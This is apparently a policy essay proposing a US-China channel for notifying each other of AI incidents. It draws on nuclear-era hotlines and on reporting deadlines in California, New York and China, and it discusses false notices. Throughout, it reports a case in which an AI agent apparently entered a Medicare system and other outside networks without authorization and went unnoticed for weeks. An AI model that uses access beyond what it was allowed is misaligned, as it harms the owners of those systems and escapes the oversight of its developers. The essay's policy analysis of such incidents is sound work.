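The range in the middle row covers every day in August. OpenAI therefore took between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia after it found out, and a reporting duty could have shortened only that delay. With a deadline of 72 hours from discovery, Australia would have heard between 7 and 37 days sooner. A 15-day deadline would have shortened the delay by at most 25 days, and not at all if OpenAI found out on or after 26 August.

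More than half of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew about the incident. Requiring companies to report the incidents they know about would do little to shorten that part of the delay, so they should also be required to look for them. If OpenAI had reviewed its agents' outside connections every week, spotted this one and reported it within 72 hours, Australia would have known by 28 June.

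OpenAI could tell the Australian government directly. An American company whose agent had entered a Chinese ministry's files might not know whom to call in Beijing, and its lawyers might advise against calling at all. A government channel would therefore be more useful with China than it would have been with Australia.

### Reporting duties in the two countries

Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal law requiring this, though the White House task force under Jay Clayton is considering one.

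Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to its emergency services office. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Medicare intrusion would probably not have counted as an incident in California, because the state's definition covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Even when a report is required, it goes to a state office that may pass it on to Washington but doesn't have to, so the officials who would warn Beijing could learn of the incident late.

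China's deadlines are much shorter. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical networks must report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other companies within four. Providers of generative AI services must also report illegal content and users who break the law with their services. But the cybersecurity rules were written for companies whose own networks suffer harm. It is unclear whether a Chinese developer would have to report that its agent had broken into someone else's system abroad. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong still urged mandatory incident reporting, which suggests that he doesn't think the existing duties are enough.

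China could therefore learn very quickly that a foreign agent had entered one of its networks, while American officials might have no report from the developer identifying the agent as its own. A short federal rule could require developers to report within 72 hours any unauthorized access by their agents to systems outside the company, even if no one was hurt.

The two governments could open the channel before such a rule exists, since each can pass on whatever it knows. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore agreed that a notification system is easy to achieve, but The Straits Times lists private-sector involvement among what is still missing.

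### How earlier warning systems performed

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following year the two governments opened a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. They chose text over voice because a written message leaves less room for mistranslation and gives the recipient time to think.

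The best-known use of this hotline was during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when the two sides exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, Washington told Moscow that the aircraft it was sending toward the ship were only going to investigate. An AI notice would serve much the same purpose, letting one side explain an alarming event before the other draws its own conclusion.

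In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The duty to notify depends on the danger of misunderstanding rather than the amount of damage, which would suit AI incidents too. There is little public evidence that either side ever sent an urgent notice under the agreement. The nearest case may be October 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan about an explosion on a Soviet missile submarine near Bermuda the day after it happened. Serious accidents were rare, so the lack of known notices doesn't prove that the agreement failed, but no one can say how well it would have worked.

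In April 1986, the Soviet government announced the Chernobyl nuclear accident two days after the explosion, when monitors in Sweden had already detected the radiation. Five months later, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which the United States and China both belong. A country reporting an accident under the convention is expected to give its time, place and nature, its likely cause and the protective steps taken.

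The convention's weak point is that each country judges for itself whether a release could matter to its neighbors. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. No government admitted to being the source, and Russia denied it, although a later study pointed to the southern Urals. Any channel for AI warnings will have the same problem, so victims will need good logs to detect incidents that other countries don't report, just as Sweden needed its monitors.

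Washington and Beijing have a worse record of reaching each other in a crisis. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, Chinese officials did not answer the US ambassador's calls for about 12 hours. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

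In these cases, Chinese officials seem to have been unwilling to speak before their leaders had decided what to say. The equipment was probably not the problem in any of them. An AI channel can allow for this by letting the duty officer confirm receipt without asking anyone and requiring approval only for the reply.

Regular use would also help. Operators of the Moscow hotline tested it every hour. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The two countries' armed forces have recently been building such a habit, and their working group on maritime safety has already agreed on its topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The AI offices could exchange a test message every week. If three in a row went unanswered, both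 governments would know that the channel was broken while it was still easy to fix.

### False notices, exposed weaknesses and excuses

A government can lie in a notice. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter protested over the hotline, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them. Soviet forces had just killed the head of that government. A notice about an AI incident is somewhat easier to check, because the recipient can compare the listed times and addresses with its own logs. The recipient can't check a stated intention this way and should treat it only as a claim. A notice is more credible if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything than if it arrives after the victim complains.

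The more serious worry is that a state could hack a ministry, get caught and blame a runaway agent. The agreement should say that a notice doesn't excuse the incident or limit how the recipient may respond. It should also require the sender to stop the agent at once and list the accounts and addresses it used. An honest sender could do this with little trouble, but a spy would have to give up his access. He could keep a second way in secret, but if the recipient later found it, nobody would believe the hack was an accident.

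Notices also reveal weaknesses on both sides. The sender admits that one of its developers lost control of an agent, and the recipient learns that its own system had a security hole. The sender already knows about the hole, so keeping quiet protects only the sender. Its intelligence agencies may prefer silence because they might want to use the hole themselves. A senior official must be able to overrule them, at least for holes in hospitals and power grids, or the sender will only give warnings about holes they don't want to exploit. The recipient can protect itself by confirming only that the message arrived, without saying whether it had already detected the agent.

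Some American officials may suspect that any international duty is a step toward regulation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A promise to warn the other side mostly avoids that objection because it doesn't limit what either country may build.

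A working channel could create a new misunderstanding if officials took silence as proof of an attack. OpenAI did not know about the Medicare intrusion for at least six weeks. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's systems instead, and the ministry had found it in July, Washington would not have known to report it. The agreement should say that the lack of a notice is not proof of an attack, and that a government that finds an unknown agent should ask the other government about it before retaliating.
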